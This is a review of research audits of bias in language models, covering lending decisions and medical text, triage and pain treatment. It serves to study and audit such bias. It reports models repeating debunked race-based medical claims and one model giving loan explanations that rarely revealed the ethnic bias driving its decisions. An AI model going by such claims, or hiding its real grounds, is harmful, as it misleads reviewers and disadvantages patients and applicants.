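| Incomplete application | Qwen2.5-7B | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Other | Mistral-7B | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

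The difference in collateral was the most widespread, and Llama-3.1 showed it in 13 of the 15 combinations. Collateral is the house, which the lender can sell if the borrower stops paying. The file's direct measure of it, the ratio of the loan to the value of the house, was the same in both versions. The district's relative income barely changed, so an argument that the neighbourhood affects the house's later sale price would have to rest mostly on the district's racial composition. American lenders once used that reasoning to justify refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods.

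The credit history code is stranger, because the files contained no credit history. Llama-Open-Finance still gave this unsupported reason for nearly half of the white versions in Georgia, and gave it more often for applicants from Black districts. Similarly, both versions of an application had the same fields, so one couldn't be less complete than the other.

"Other" is the least useful reason to receive, because it gives the applicant nothing to fix or dispute. Mistral's large difference in New York is based on few cases. It refused 20.9% of the 373 applications in each version, or about 78, and cited "Other" for roughly 40 of them in the minority version and 6 in the other. But it also cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority version in 10 other combinations.

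Agarwal and colleagues compared the models' reasons with the real lender's reasons for the same application. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of reasons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the lender cited debt and collateral, and the model cited debt and "Other", the similarity is 1/3. Average similarities were only 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the four models, they were usually slightly lower for the minority version, even though that was the version the lender had seen. Most of the reasons a model added for minority districts were therefore not the lender's.

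The models' reasons for denial only partly match those of lenders in general. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on confidential HMDA data showing that lenders gave collateral as a reason less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, whereas collateral appeared more often in the models' denials for minority districts. Both the lenders and the models used "Other" more often for these groups.

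The researchers list several limitations. Without credit scores, savings or employment records, the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a complete file. About 53% of eligible applications from Hispanic districts in Texas could not be matched to a suitable white district, and those applicants may differ from the rest. The prompts all used the same chat format, which differed from the one most of the models had learned in training. This could have affected how closely the models followed instructions, including the anti-bias instructions, which had mixed results. All four models were small, and no human reviewed their decisions.

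### Other loans and other countries

Mortgages in the United States dominate this research because HMDA makes the applications public. Evidence on other loans is thinner and less consistent.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, on consumer loans and found a bias in the opposite direction. Across 1,490 cases, the model favoured ethnic-minority applicants by 6 percentage points. In one case, a janitor with a poor credit score and a reported income of $156,564 wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. The model questioned the income when the file named one ethnicity and accepted it when the file named the other. It mentioned ethnicity in its written reasoning only 1.7% of the time, so a lender reading the explanations would be unlikely to notice the bias.

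In *MASCA* (2025), a team of language-model agents assessed credit applications. Switching the applicant's sex changed 14 of 115 decisions. When male applicants were changed to female, the system's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 58.3%, but this doesn't show whether women received fewer loans. Each agent's output can also vary from run to run, so some of the 14 changes may be random.

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-weight models applicants' details, including sex, from loan records in Ghana, Germany and the United States, and compared the models' predictions with the records. Google's Gemma-2-27B had one of the largest differences, an equal opportunity gap of 17 percentage points in favour of men on the American data. FinMA-7B, a finance-trained model, had a gap of 16 points on the German data.

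These gaps probably mean very little. Azime and colleagues included a baseline that guessed at random and so could not discriminate, yet its equal opportunity gaps were 38 points on the German data and 35 on the American data. They tested on only a fifth of each data set, about 120 applicants for Ghana, 200 for Germany and 290 for the United States. Even fewer were both female and qualified, so chance alone can produce a large gap. The gaps near zero are not reassuring either, because several models gave nearly everyone the same answer.

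The study's more useful finding is that the format of an applicant's details changed both the models' accuracy and the gap between men and women. The researchers tried several formats, such as a list of labelled fields or a sentence beginning "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". With the labelled fields, no model predicted as well as a simple logistic regression, so a lender would have had little reason to use a language model for this task.

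*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) described three small businesses competing for a $50,000 loan at banks in places such as Kansas, London, Dubai and Mumbai, and asked which application most loan officers there would approve. A model could describe local prejudice accurately without showing the same bias in its own decisions, so this design cannot show how the model itself would decide a loan.

### Could the gaps reflect real risk?

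A defender of these models might argue that group membership helps predict risk because loan files are incomplete. If Black borrowers were more likely to miss payments than others with the same credit score, because they had lower savings or less secure jobs, a lender that cared only about profit would charge them more. Economists call this statistical discrimination, as opposed to taste-based discrimination, in which a lender dislikes a group and is willing to lose money by turning its members away. US lenders may not use race in their decisions on either ground, but the distinction affects how much profit a lender would lose by removing the gap.

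Research on real lenders partly supports the defence. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential records and found that minority applicants tend to have much lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the house. These and other observable risks explained most of the difference in denial rates, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. They attribute at least some of that gap to risks they could not observe directly.

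However, most of this does not apply to the audits, which gave Black and white applicants the same credit scores and debts. Only the unobserved risks could justify a difference in the audits. Even if those risks explained the full 1 to 2 points, that would be less than a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point gap.

Another argument in defence of the models is that they should rely less on race when they have more information about the applicant. Cook and Kazinnik think their results fit this pattern. Four of the five models treated the two applicants differently in fewer cases when they had the fuller file. But the average interest-rate gap grew in two of the models, and in Command R it changed direction.

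Bowen and colleagues tested the defence more directly. They matched 1,000 approved mortgages from 2022 with Freddie Mac records, which give the borrowers' real credit scores and whether they later fell at least 30 days behind on payments. GPT-4 Turbo recommended a rate for each loan, first without the borrower's race and then with the true race stated. The table compares Black borrowers with the others, before and after adjusting for credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio.

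| Outcome for Black borrowers | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Fell behind on payments | +1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Real lender's interest rate, relative to the market | +15 basis points | +3 |
| Model's rate, race not stated | +30 | +6 |
| Model's rate, race stated | +68 | +43 |

When the borrower's race was not stated, the model's interest rates predicted late payments better than the real lenders' rates did, though they added little predictive power beyond the credit score. The adjusted racial gap in its rates was also small and statistically insignificant, like the lenders'. When race was stated, the model added a surcharge that the lenders had not charged and that the borrowers' payment records did not justify.

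The payment records are a weak test, though, because the published averages imply that only about 55 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black. The adjusted estimate of the difference in late payments is −2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +6. The model charged about 46 basis points more for each standard deviation drop in credit score, and each such drop went with a 6.9-point rise in late payments. At that rate, a surcharge of 43 basis points would match the risk of a group that paid late about 6.5 points more often. That is just outside the interval, so the surcharge looks too large to be a fair price for risk, but a smaller real difference in late payments remains possible.

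The sample also contained only approved loans, so it cannot show whether the Black applicants whom a model would refuse are worse risks than white applicants with identical files. If the lenders had held Black applicants to a higher standard, the ones they approved would look safer than Black applicants in general.

Other research on real lenders is evidence against the defence, especially for interest rates. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer, but that their loans cost nearly the same. Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing Fair Lending*, found that lenders who settled lawsuits over discrimination against Black borrowers then refused fewer Black applicants, which offset their earlier gap relative to competitors. Those lenders could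 apparently have approved more people before, although a lower refusal rate doesn't prove that the additional loans were sound.

The models' inconsistency is perhaps the best evidence against the defence, because models that treat the same groups differently cannot all be measuring the same hidden risk. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the groups that the older models had mostly penalised. In the mortgage decisions that Tripathy and Buckmann studied, Gemma-3 approved the two groups almost equally, even though it distinguished between them internally. An estimate of the applicant's risk also should not depend on who the loan officer is, but Mistral's surcharge became a discount when the prompt changed the officer's race.

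## False beliefs and stereotypes in medical text written by models

Much of what language models produce in medicine is prose, such as an answer to a doctor's question, a teaching case or a summary of a long record, which makes harm harder to count than refusals in a mortgage audit. A false or slanted sentence harms a patient only if somebody acts on it, perhaps by using the wrong formula, ruling out a disease too soon or deciding that a person can manage without help. Most of the research examines only the text and does not follow patients to see who lost care, so the harm is usually inferred.

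### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the amount of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in a blood sample. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower figure means weaker kidneys. For years the standard American formulas raised the eGFR of Black patients, on the assumption that they had more muscle and therefore a higher normal level of creatinine. One widely used 2009 formula multiplied their eGFR by 1.159. In 2021 a task force of US kidney organisations recommended a formula that leaves race out.

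The multiplier matters near a threshold. An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months normally means chronic kidney disease, and at 20 or less a US patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant. If a Black patient's eGFR is 55, the multiplier raises it to 64, and the doctor may see no disease to treat. If it later falls to 18, the multiplier raises it to 21, so the patient can't yet build up waiting time, although a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test could.

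Lung tests had a similar problem. They measure the air a person can blow out as a percentage of the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height, and older reference values set that amount lower for Black patients. If the expected amount is 3.5 litres and a patient blows out 2.6, the result is 74%, below the 80% that many doctors have used as a rough lower limit. If the expected amount is reduced by 12% because the patient is Black, the result rises to 84% and looks normal.

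Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested whether chatbots would repeat these adjustments and other false beliefs about race. Between May and August 2023, they put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, five times each. Two doctors checked every answer for debunked claims. When asked simply how to calculate eGFR, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race, and sometimes defended this with the claim about muscle. The models adjusted lung capacity for race only when the question mentioned a Black man or woman. The kidney answers are more worrying because a doctor could get the old formula without mentioning race. The models also invented some equations.

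All four models described differences in skin thickness between Black and white people that do not exist, and all four correctly denied a difference in brain size. On pain thresholds, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, while some of Claude's answers described a biological difference. Some medical trainees hold the same false beliefs. The wrong answers often appeared in only some of the five runs, so a hospital that asked each question only once could easily have missed them.

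Laboratories usually report eGFR with the blood test results, so a doctor has little reason to ask a chatbot for the formula. The error is more likely to cause harm when a patient asks a chatbot to explain a result, or when a model does the calculation inside larger software. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the 2023 answers are not a reliable indication of how current models would answer questions about kidneys or lungs.

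Young and Matthews's second study provides better recent evidence on pain. It tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. A model that had learned the belief that Black patients feel less pain and applied it to these cases should rate their pain lower. In every comparison, the results ruled out a true gap of one point in rated pain on a scale from 0 to 10. On the cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a gap of even a quarter of a point.

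### Stereotyped cases and missed diagnoses

A true statement about a group can also do harm if a model exaggerates it. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of 18 conditions. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 of the 1,000 patients were Black and 810 were Black women. The disease is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but the model left out almost everyone else. For hepatitis B and tuberculosis, it over-represented Asian and Hispanic patients, though it generally under-represented both groups. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally, it mostly described men.

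Someone who asks for one case may want a typical patient, and giving one is fine for a single example. But a thousand separate requests will then produce the same typical patient a thousand times, which becomes a problem when a medical school builds a course from such cases or a developer trains another model on them. Telling GPT-4 to avoid bias did not fix this, because it then produced too many women and Black patients for every disease, regardless of who actually gets it.

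A model that exaggerates a real difference between groups can lead doctors to miss cases. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B see a doctor about the same cough, and 60 from A and 40 from B have a certain lung disease. The doctor orders a scan whenever the chance of disease is at least 3%. The true chances are 6% and 4%, so everyone gets a scan. But suppose the doctor relies on a model that has the total number of cases right but places 97% of them in group A. Its estimates are 9.7% and 0.3%, so nobody in group B gets a scan and the doctor misses all 40 of their cases. People in group A could also be harmed if the doctor settles on the expected disease and stops looking for another.

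This assumes that a model diagnoses patients in the same proportions as it invents them, which is doubtful. Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race and gender. In seven cases, the correct diagnosis moved significantly on the model's list. But no group consistently got worse results, and the model did not consistently rank a disease higher for the groups that get it more often.

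In a case of a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety higher as a possible diagnosis for women than for men (an average rank of 7.5 against 8.6). That looks like an old stereotype about women's symptoms, but the model put the clot first for both, so a doctor using the list would still have found it. The shift would matter more in the case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, because the top diagnosis changed with the patient's race. GPT-4 put the correct answer, infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), first for every white patient, but for only 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the rest, it put gonorrhoea of the throat first.

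GPT-4 rated white men as more likely to be exaggerating their pain than Black, Hispanic or Asian patients of either sex, so its judgements of patients' honesty were not all unfavourable to minorities. It also rated Black men as more likely than women of any group to be abusing Percocet, an opioid painkiller.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the case-writing test on two models that reason in writing before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They counted a condition as misrepresented if the share of any race or either gender differed from the US figure by more than 20 percentage points.

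| Model | Race misrepresented | Gender misrepresented | Median excess of Black patients (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 conditions | 12 of 18 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study rather than a new run, so the comparison is rough. Still, reasoning evidently did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group, and the model then selected a patient from that group without using actual percentages.

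Other work suggests that the pattern depends on the disease. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven open-weight models all got the balance of men and women wrong for 14 of 20 diseases when they generated patient records. By contrast, *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* (2024) found no general excess of Black or Hispanic patients in the cancer cases that three chatbots wrote, although ChatGPT and Gemini linked these patients to substance abuse more often than they did white or Asian patients.

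Heart disease is a useful test because doctors have a history of missing it in women. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had two models write 15,000 heart and circulation cases each. GPT-4 made 90% of its heart failure patients men, though men are only about half of real patients. The newer GPT-4o was somewhat closer to reality overall, but it made 93% of its heart attack patients men, compared with about 61% in reality.

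The researchers then took 50 real hospital notes, made a male and a female version of each, and asked GPT-4o 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 50 notes. It was worse for the woman in eight and better in three, all involving blood clots. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which ranked 6.2 on average for the man and 9.1 for the woman. These aneurysms are much more common in men, so there is some reason to rank them lower for a woman, but a woman who has one needs the diagnosis just as much. Several other gaps were tiny. Coronary artery disease, which the paper's abstract lists among the conditions less accurately diagnosed in women, ranked 3.03 for the man and 3.06 for the woman.

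The accuracy of newer models' diagnoses may vary less by race. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) found no significant racial differences in accuracy for GPT-5 when it worked from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had four small but significant differences in total. The study made 108 such comparisons across the three models, and about five would look significant by chance.

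Published studies probably overstate how common these biases are. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* and counted 22 as finding bias, but warned that studies finding no bias are less likely to be published. Their count also seems high, because their table describes three of the studies as finding no discernible or significant bias. In one of the three, GPT-4's diagnoses were about equally accurate across racial groups.

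### Summaries that understate need

Zack and colleagues expected models to show less bias when they summarise a record than when they suggest a diagnosis. This is plausible because the record already contains the facts, but a summary can still leave some out.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, taken from real records at a London council. Rickman had Meta's Llama 3 rewrite each description with the person's gender swapped, and kept 617 pairs whose sentences and word counts matched. Small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, then summarised the male and female versions at six lengths. Two older models, BART and T5, also summarised them and showed some differences between men and women.

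Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or choice of words, but Gemma did. It used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. It wrote "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex", usually about a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It more often described the document instead of the person when the person was a woman, with openings such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs."

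In one pair of descriptions, the man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". In another, an 84-year-old man living alone had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman with the same notes was described as independent "despite her limitations".

English councils allocate care according to need, and a manager with a long list of cases may decide from the summaries whom to visit first. On these two summaries, the man would probably get the earlier visit. The woman could then fall while she waits, even though no one refused her care. A visit in person should correct some of the false impression, though Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect it to correct all of it. He measured the summaries, not the managers' decisions, and his examples are the clearest cases. The overall difference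 in health-related words was much smaller, at 5% to 8%.

An auditor could also misread this bias. Gemma's summaries of women were more positive in tone, which puts women at a disadvantage in a system that gives help to those who seem worst off. An auditor who searched for negative language would have concluded that the model favoured women. A check for invented facts would have missed the bias too, because Gemma had mostly left out true diagnoses. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms across all the summaries and found only 18 invented diagnoses.

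### Doubt and blame in patients' notes

A summary can also pass on a slant already in the record. Doctors sometimes write that a patient "claims" to be in pain or "refused" treatment, and studies have found that such wording leads other doctors to treat the patient less aggressively.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether stigmatizing language affects models as well. They wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, and left the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose one of four treatment options for each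 case. The researchers scored the least extensive option 0, the two middle options 50 each and the most extensive 100.

All nine models shifted towards less aggressive treatment. A single stigmatising sentence made a significant difference, and adding more increased the effect. Doubt had the strongest effect on treatment. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no laboratory test can confirm it and a model therefore has little evidence to weigh against a sceptical note.

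The wording clearly sways the models, but some of the rewording changed the facts as well as the tone. A patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and a careful doctor might treat those two patients differently. A lower score is also not always worse for the patient, because it can mean less unnecessary treatment. For knee pain, the top-scoring answer was to order an MRI scan and refer the patient to a surgeon, which many people with arthritis don't need.

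Changing the patient's race, sex or name had far less effect than changing the wording. Stigmatising language can still produce a racial gap if doctors use it more often about one group, and there is evidence that they do. A counterfactual audit misses this kind of disparate impact. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12% of Black patients and 6% of white patients have a note that casts doubt on their pain, and that a model withholds stronger pain relief from 30% of patients with such a note and 10% of the rest. It then withholds it from 12.4% of Black patients and 11.2% of white patients. The gap between the groups is small, although patients with such a note are three times as likely to go without stronger pain relief.

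Models now write many of these notes from recordings of the consultation. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 AI-drafted sections of notes from clinics in California with the versions that clinicians signed. At least one of 251 potentially stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions. Clinicians had removed 4,014 instances of these terms and added 7,253.

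The word list overstates the problem because it also matches harmless phrases. "Control" made up about a third of all the matches in the drafts, and it is harmless in "blood pressure control". "Failure" is often part of "heart failure". But the clinicians' additions also included "refused", "unreliable" and "poor historian", a term for a patient who gives a confused or untrustworthy account. On balance, the clinicians' editing made the language slightly worse in these clinics. A model that later summarises the notes can repeat those words to a doctor who has never met the patient.

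Models may also assign blame by group when the prompt contains no medical note. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The children differed only in sex, race, family income or whether they lived in a city or the country, and the prompt stated that all other conditions were equal. The questions covered six areas, including diet, sleep and genetics, and the researchers ran each question three times. When both children had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the chatbots chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 cases. Six of the seven chose the Black child over the white child in most areas. The seventh, ChatGPT, rated the two children's risk as equal in all six.

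Obesity is more common among poor children and among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so a chatbot that took the question to be about national statistics was not wrong. But if everything else is equal, including food, housing and neighbourhood, most of the usual explanations no longer apply, and giving one child a higher risk suggests that something about the child is to blame. The answers on genetics come closest to the false biological beliefs in the 2023 chatbots. Both children had obese parents, yet every chatbot except ChatGPT said the Black, Asian or Hispanic child had a higher risk than the white child.

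When asked for general advice about a child of unstated background, none of the chatbots used stigmatising language. But they seldom mentioned causes outside the family's control, such as food prices or neighbourhood safety. Qwen did so in 39% of its answers, ChatGPT in 11% and GLM in none. The same chatbot could therefore tell a low-income parent both that the child is at higher risk and that the remedy is better habits.

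It is unclear which child would lose care as a result. A doctor who believed the chatbot might help the poorer child by screening them earlier, but overlook a richer child with the same habits. The poorer child would lose out if the doctor blamed the child's weight on the family's way of life and did not look for a medical cause.

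## Triage, testing and treatment recommendations

It is easier to see who might lose care when a model recommends how soon a patient should see a doctor, which tests to order or which drug to give than when it writes a summary or a teaching case. Researchers have tested such recommendations on many thousands of written cases, and the results conflict. A patient's housing or gender identity changed the advice substantially in some audits, while race and sex made almost no difference in a broad audit of pain treatment. All of these decisions were simulated and did not affect any patient's care.

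### A thousand emergency cases

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. (Mahmud Omar also led the review of 24 bias studies mentioned earlier.) *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports 32 patient backgrounds and 1.7 million answers, or about six for each combination of model, case and background. The clinical details of each case stayed the same across backgrounds. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the researchers compared the answers with a baseline derived from doctors' judgements and with each model's answers to a control version that left out the patient's background.

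According to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou's summary of the results, the models more often directed patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other sexual and gender minorities) towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as the doctors' baseline called for. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and often recommended only basic tests or none for low-income patients.

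The figure of six to seven compares the models with doctors, so it partly reflects how often the models recommend these assessments for patients in general. Suppose doctors would assess 2 patients in 100, while a model recommends assessment for 8 in 100 when given no background information and for 12 in 100 when the patients are described as transgender. The model then recommends six times as many assessments as the doctors, but describing the patients as transgender raised its own rate by only 50%.

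A later study by some of the same researchers found effects of about that size when it compared each model's answers with its own control answers. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented cases from a clinic for stomach and bowel complaints, each in a control version and 33 versions with a patient description. The models answered four questions about each version: whether the bowel disease was functional (not explained by physical damage), and whether the patient needed more tests, an endoscopy or a referral for mental health care.

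The last question produced the largest and most frequent differences. Compared with the control, the odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women, 1.49 times for low-income patients and 1.48 times for unemployed patients. Odds 1.5 times as high would raise a referral rate of 20% to about 27%. The researchers used only one prompt wording. They also did not examine how the ten models differed, so a few models could account for much of the effect.

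### Harm from unneeded care

In the emergency study, the models recommended urgent care and invasive procedures more often for Black and unhoused patients, but unnecessary care can harm patients. An invasive procedure can cause bleeding or infection. A CT scan involves radiation and may reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to further tests. A needless mental health assessment can delay the search for a physical cause, and once it is in the record, the next doctor may take the patient's symptoms less seriously. In a full emergency department, moving one patient up the queue also makes someone else wait longer.

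The income result is ambiguous for the same reason. Low-income patients got the worse advice if the cases called for a scan, while high-income patients got the worse advice, and a larger bill, if they didn't. An audit that only counts recommendations can't distinguish the two, so the comparison with doctors' judgements matters even though it makes the ratios harder to interpret.

### Urgency scores for men and women

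Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). Giving a patient too low a priority is called undertriage, and there is evidence that nurses and doctors have undertriaged women with heart problems.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether models do the same. They took Boston emergency department records, which gave each patient's age, complaint, vital signs and medications, and added invented first names because the records contained none. They made a second version of each case with the opposite gender and a new name typical of the same race. Five models assigned an urgency level to both versions of 9,346 cases. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how many more times per 100 cases the woman received the less urgent level than the man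 did.

| Model | Level changed | Woman less urgent ÷ man less urgent | Net disadvantage to women (per 100 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (not significant) | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (not significant) | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

The share of changed levels, which ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%, greatly overstates the effect of gender in some of these models. When the researchers removed the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should have been identical. Nemotron still gave them different levels 63.5% of the time and DeepSeek 11.9%, so many of the changes were noise. But random changes should fall equally on men and women, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of gender's effect. DeepSeek clearly put women at a disadvantage, Gemini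 did so to a lesser degree, and Nemotron slightly favoured them.

An earlier study that Young and Matthews cite found an effect of similar size. In a test based on more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, a model gave otherwise identical cases a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as female.

A hospital could easily miss DeepSeek's bias because the model would pass a common fairness check. Among patients it assigned the same triage level, nearly equal shares of men and women were later admitted to hospital, and the largest gap was 1.3 percentage points. The measured bias also depends on which cue signals the patient's gender. When the researchers changed only the gender and kept the name, DeepSeek still undertriaged women more often, by 1.57 to 1, but Gemini's bias disappeared.

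All five models rarely recognised the sickest patients, which was a more serious problem than gender bias. Nurses had put 16.8% of the sampled cases at level 1, but Gemini put only 1.6% there. It rated 78% of the nurses' level 1 cases as level 2. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which read only a few lines of text, while a nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe. Young and Matthews therefore describe their test as assigning levels from text, not as triage.

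*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), another triage audit, varied sex and race together. According to Young and Matthews' summary, the models favored some demographic groups in particular clinical situations, but handled missing or unfamiliar data better than conventional machine learning did.

### Homelessness, drug use and psychiatric history

Rating a patient as less urgent does harm if that patient then waits behind someone less sick. Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore judged changes in priority against patients' outcomes in their triage audit. Young and Matthews report in their pain audit that the study found harmful changes when the file mentioned a psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent earlier visits or the patient's age. It found none from race, language or insurance status.

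Several other results fit this pattern. In the bowel study, unhoused patients of every race had higher odds of a mental health referral. Huang and colleagues found that sceptical wording in a patient's notes affected treatment far more than the patient's race did. A likely reason, as with the stereotype tests described earlier, is that developers have worked hardest on reducing racial bias.

Race may still matter indirectly. Black Americans are over-represented among homeless people, so a model that wrongly lowers the priority of homeless patients will disproportionately harm Black patients.

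Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on similar details in children's cases, including housing, insurance, earlier visits and how the child arrived. They counted shifts towards less urgent care separately from shifts towards more urgent care, and also reported changes of more than one level. Separating the two directions is useful because undertriage endangers the child being assessed, while overtriage takes staff away from other children.

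### Insurance, income and education in Chinese models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested versions of three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*. They adapted each of 19 teaching cases for 32 kinds of patient, who differed in sex, ethnicity (Han Chinese or a minority), education, income and health insurance. Each model answered every version of each case 25 times.

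Insurance had the clearest effect. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Most of this gap came from Qwen. The gaps for ethnic minorities and low-income patients were about one percentage point each.

Liu and colleagues interpret a referral to another hospital as a possible refusal of treatment, because Chinese hospitals may want to avoid patients who can't pay. In many countries, such a referral would mean access to a specialist, but their interpretation is plausible because the cases differed only in the patient's ability to pay. The study measured only the recommendation, so it can't show whether the other hospital would have given worse care.

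The diagnoses changed too, but no group consistently got worse ones. Altering the patient's background significantly changed how high the models ranked the correct main diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. In the most extreme example, Qwen included the correct diagnosis, a panic attack, among its top three 98.3% of the time when the patient had only a primary school education, and 30.8% of the time when they had been to university. The less educated patient got the better answer here, but might have got the worse one if the symptoms had come from a heart attack.

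In a separate task, the models agreed more strongly that pain treatment was needed when the patient was a man. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women in one case, and 3.24 and 3.07 in another. These differences are statistically significant but small. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in recommendations for scans, whereas the emergency study found that models recommended more scans for high-income patients. The studies used different countries, cases and models, so each result could be right for its own setting.

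### Pain treatment

The pain audit by Young and Matthews, from November 2026, is the strongest evidence that current models can make a medical decision unaffected by the patient's race or sex. Its second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as written reasoning switched on or off. The models assessed six emergency or post-operative cases, and most also assessed 50 clinician-written cases about cancer pain, chronic pain and recovery from surgery. Each patient was a Black, white, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, which the researchers indicated with a label in one condition and a name in the other. The models rated the patient's pain and decided on painkillers.

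The researchers made 1,386 comparisons between white men and the other groups. Only 25 were statistically significant before correction for the number of comparisons, and none were afterward. The pain ratings were also statistically equivalent across groups, meaning that the data rule out a difference of more than one point out of ten. This is stronger evidence than the lack of a significant difference, which may only mean that a study was too small. The largest difference in ratings on the 50 clinician-written cases was 0.17 points.

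When the researchers corrected only for the comparisons within a single configuration and question, six differences remained. All six favoured Black patients, if a higher pain rating or more opioids counts as an advantage. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Opioids are addictive, so a bias towards offering them could also do harm.

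The first study, of four open-weight models, provides much weaker evidence against bias in opioid decisions. It used only six cases and could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points between groups. It could therefore have missed a bias as large as those found in human doctors. The gap between white and Black patients in the Atlanta emergency department described earlier was 17 points. In another emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 56% of men and 45% of women with similar pain scores received an opioid.

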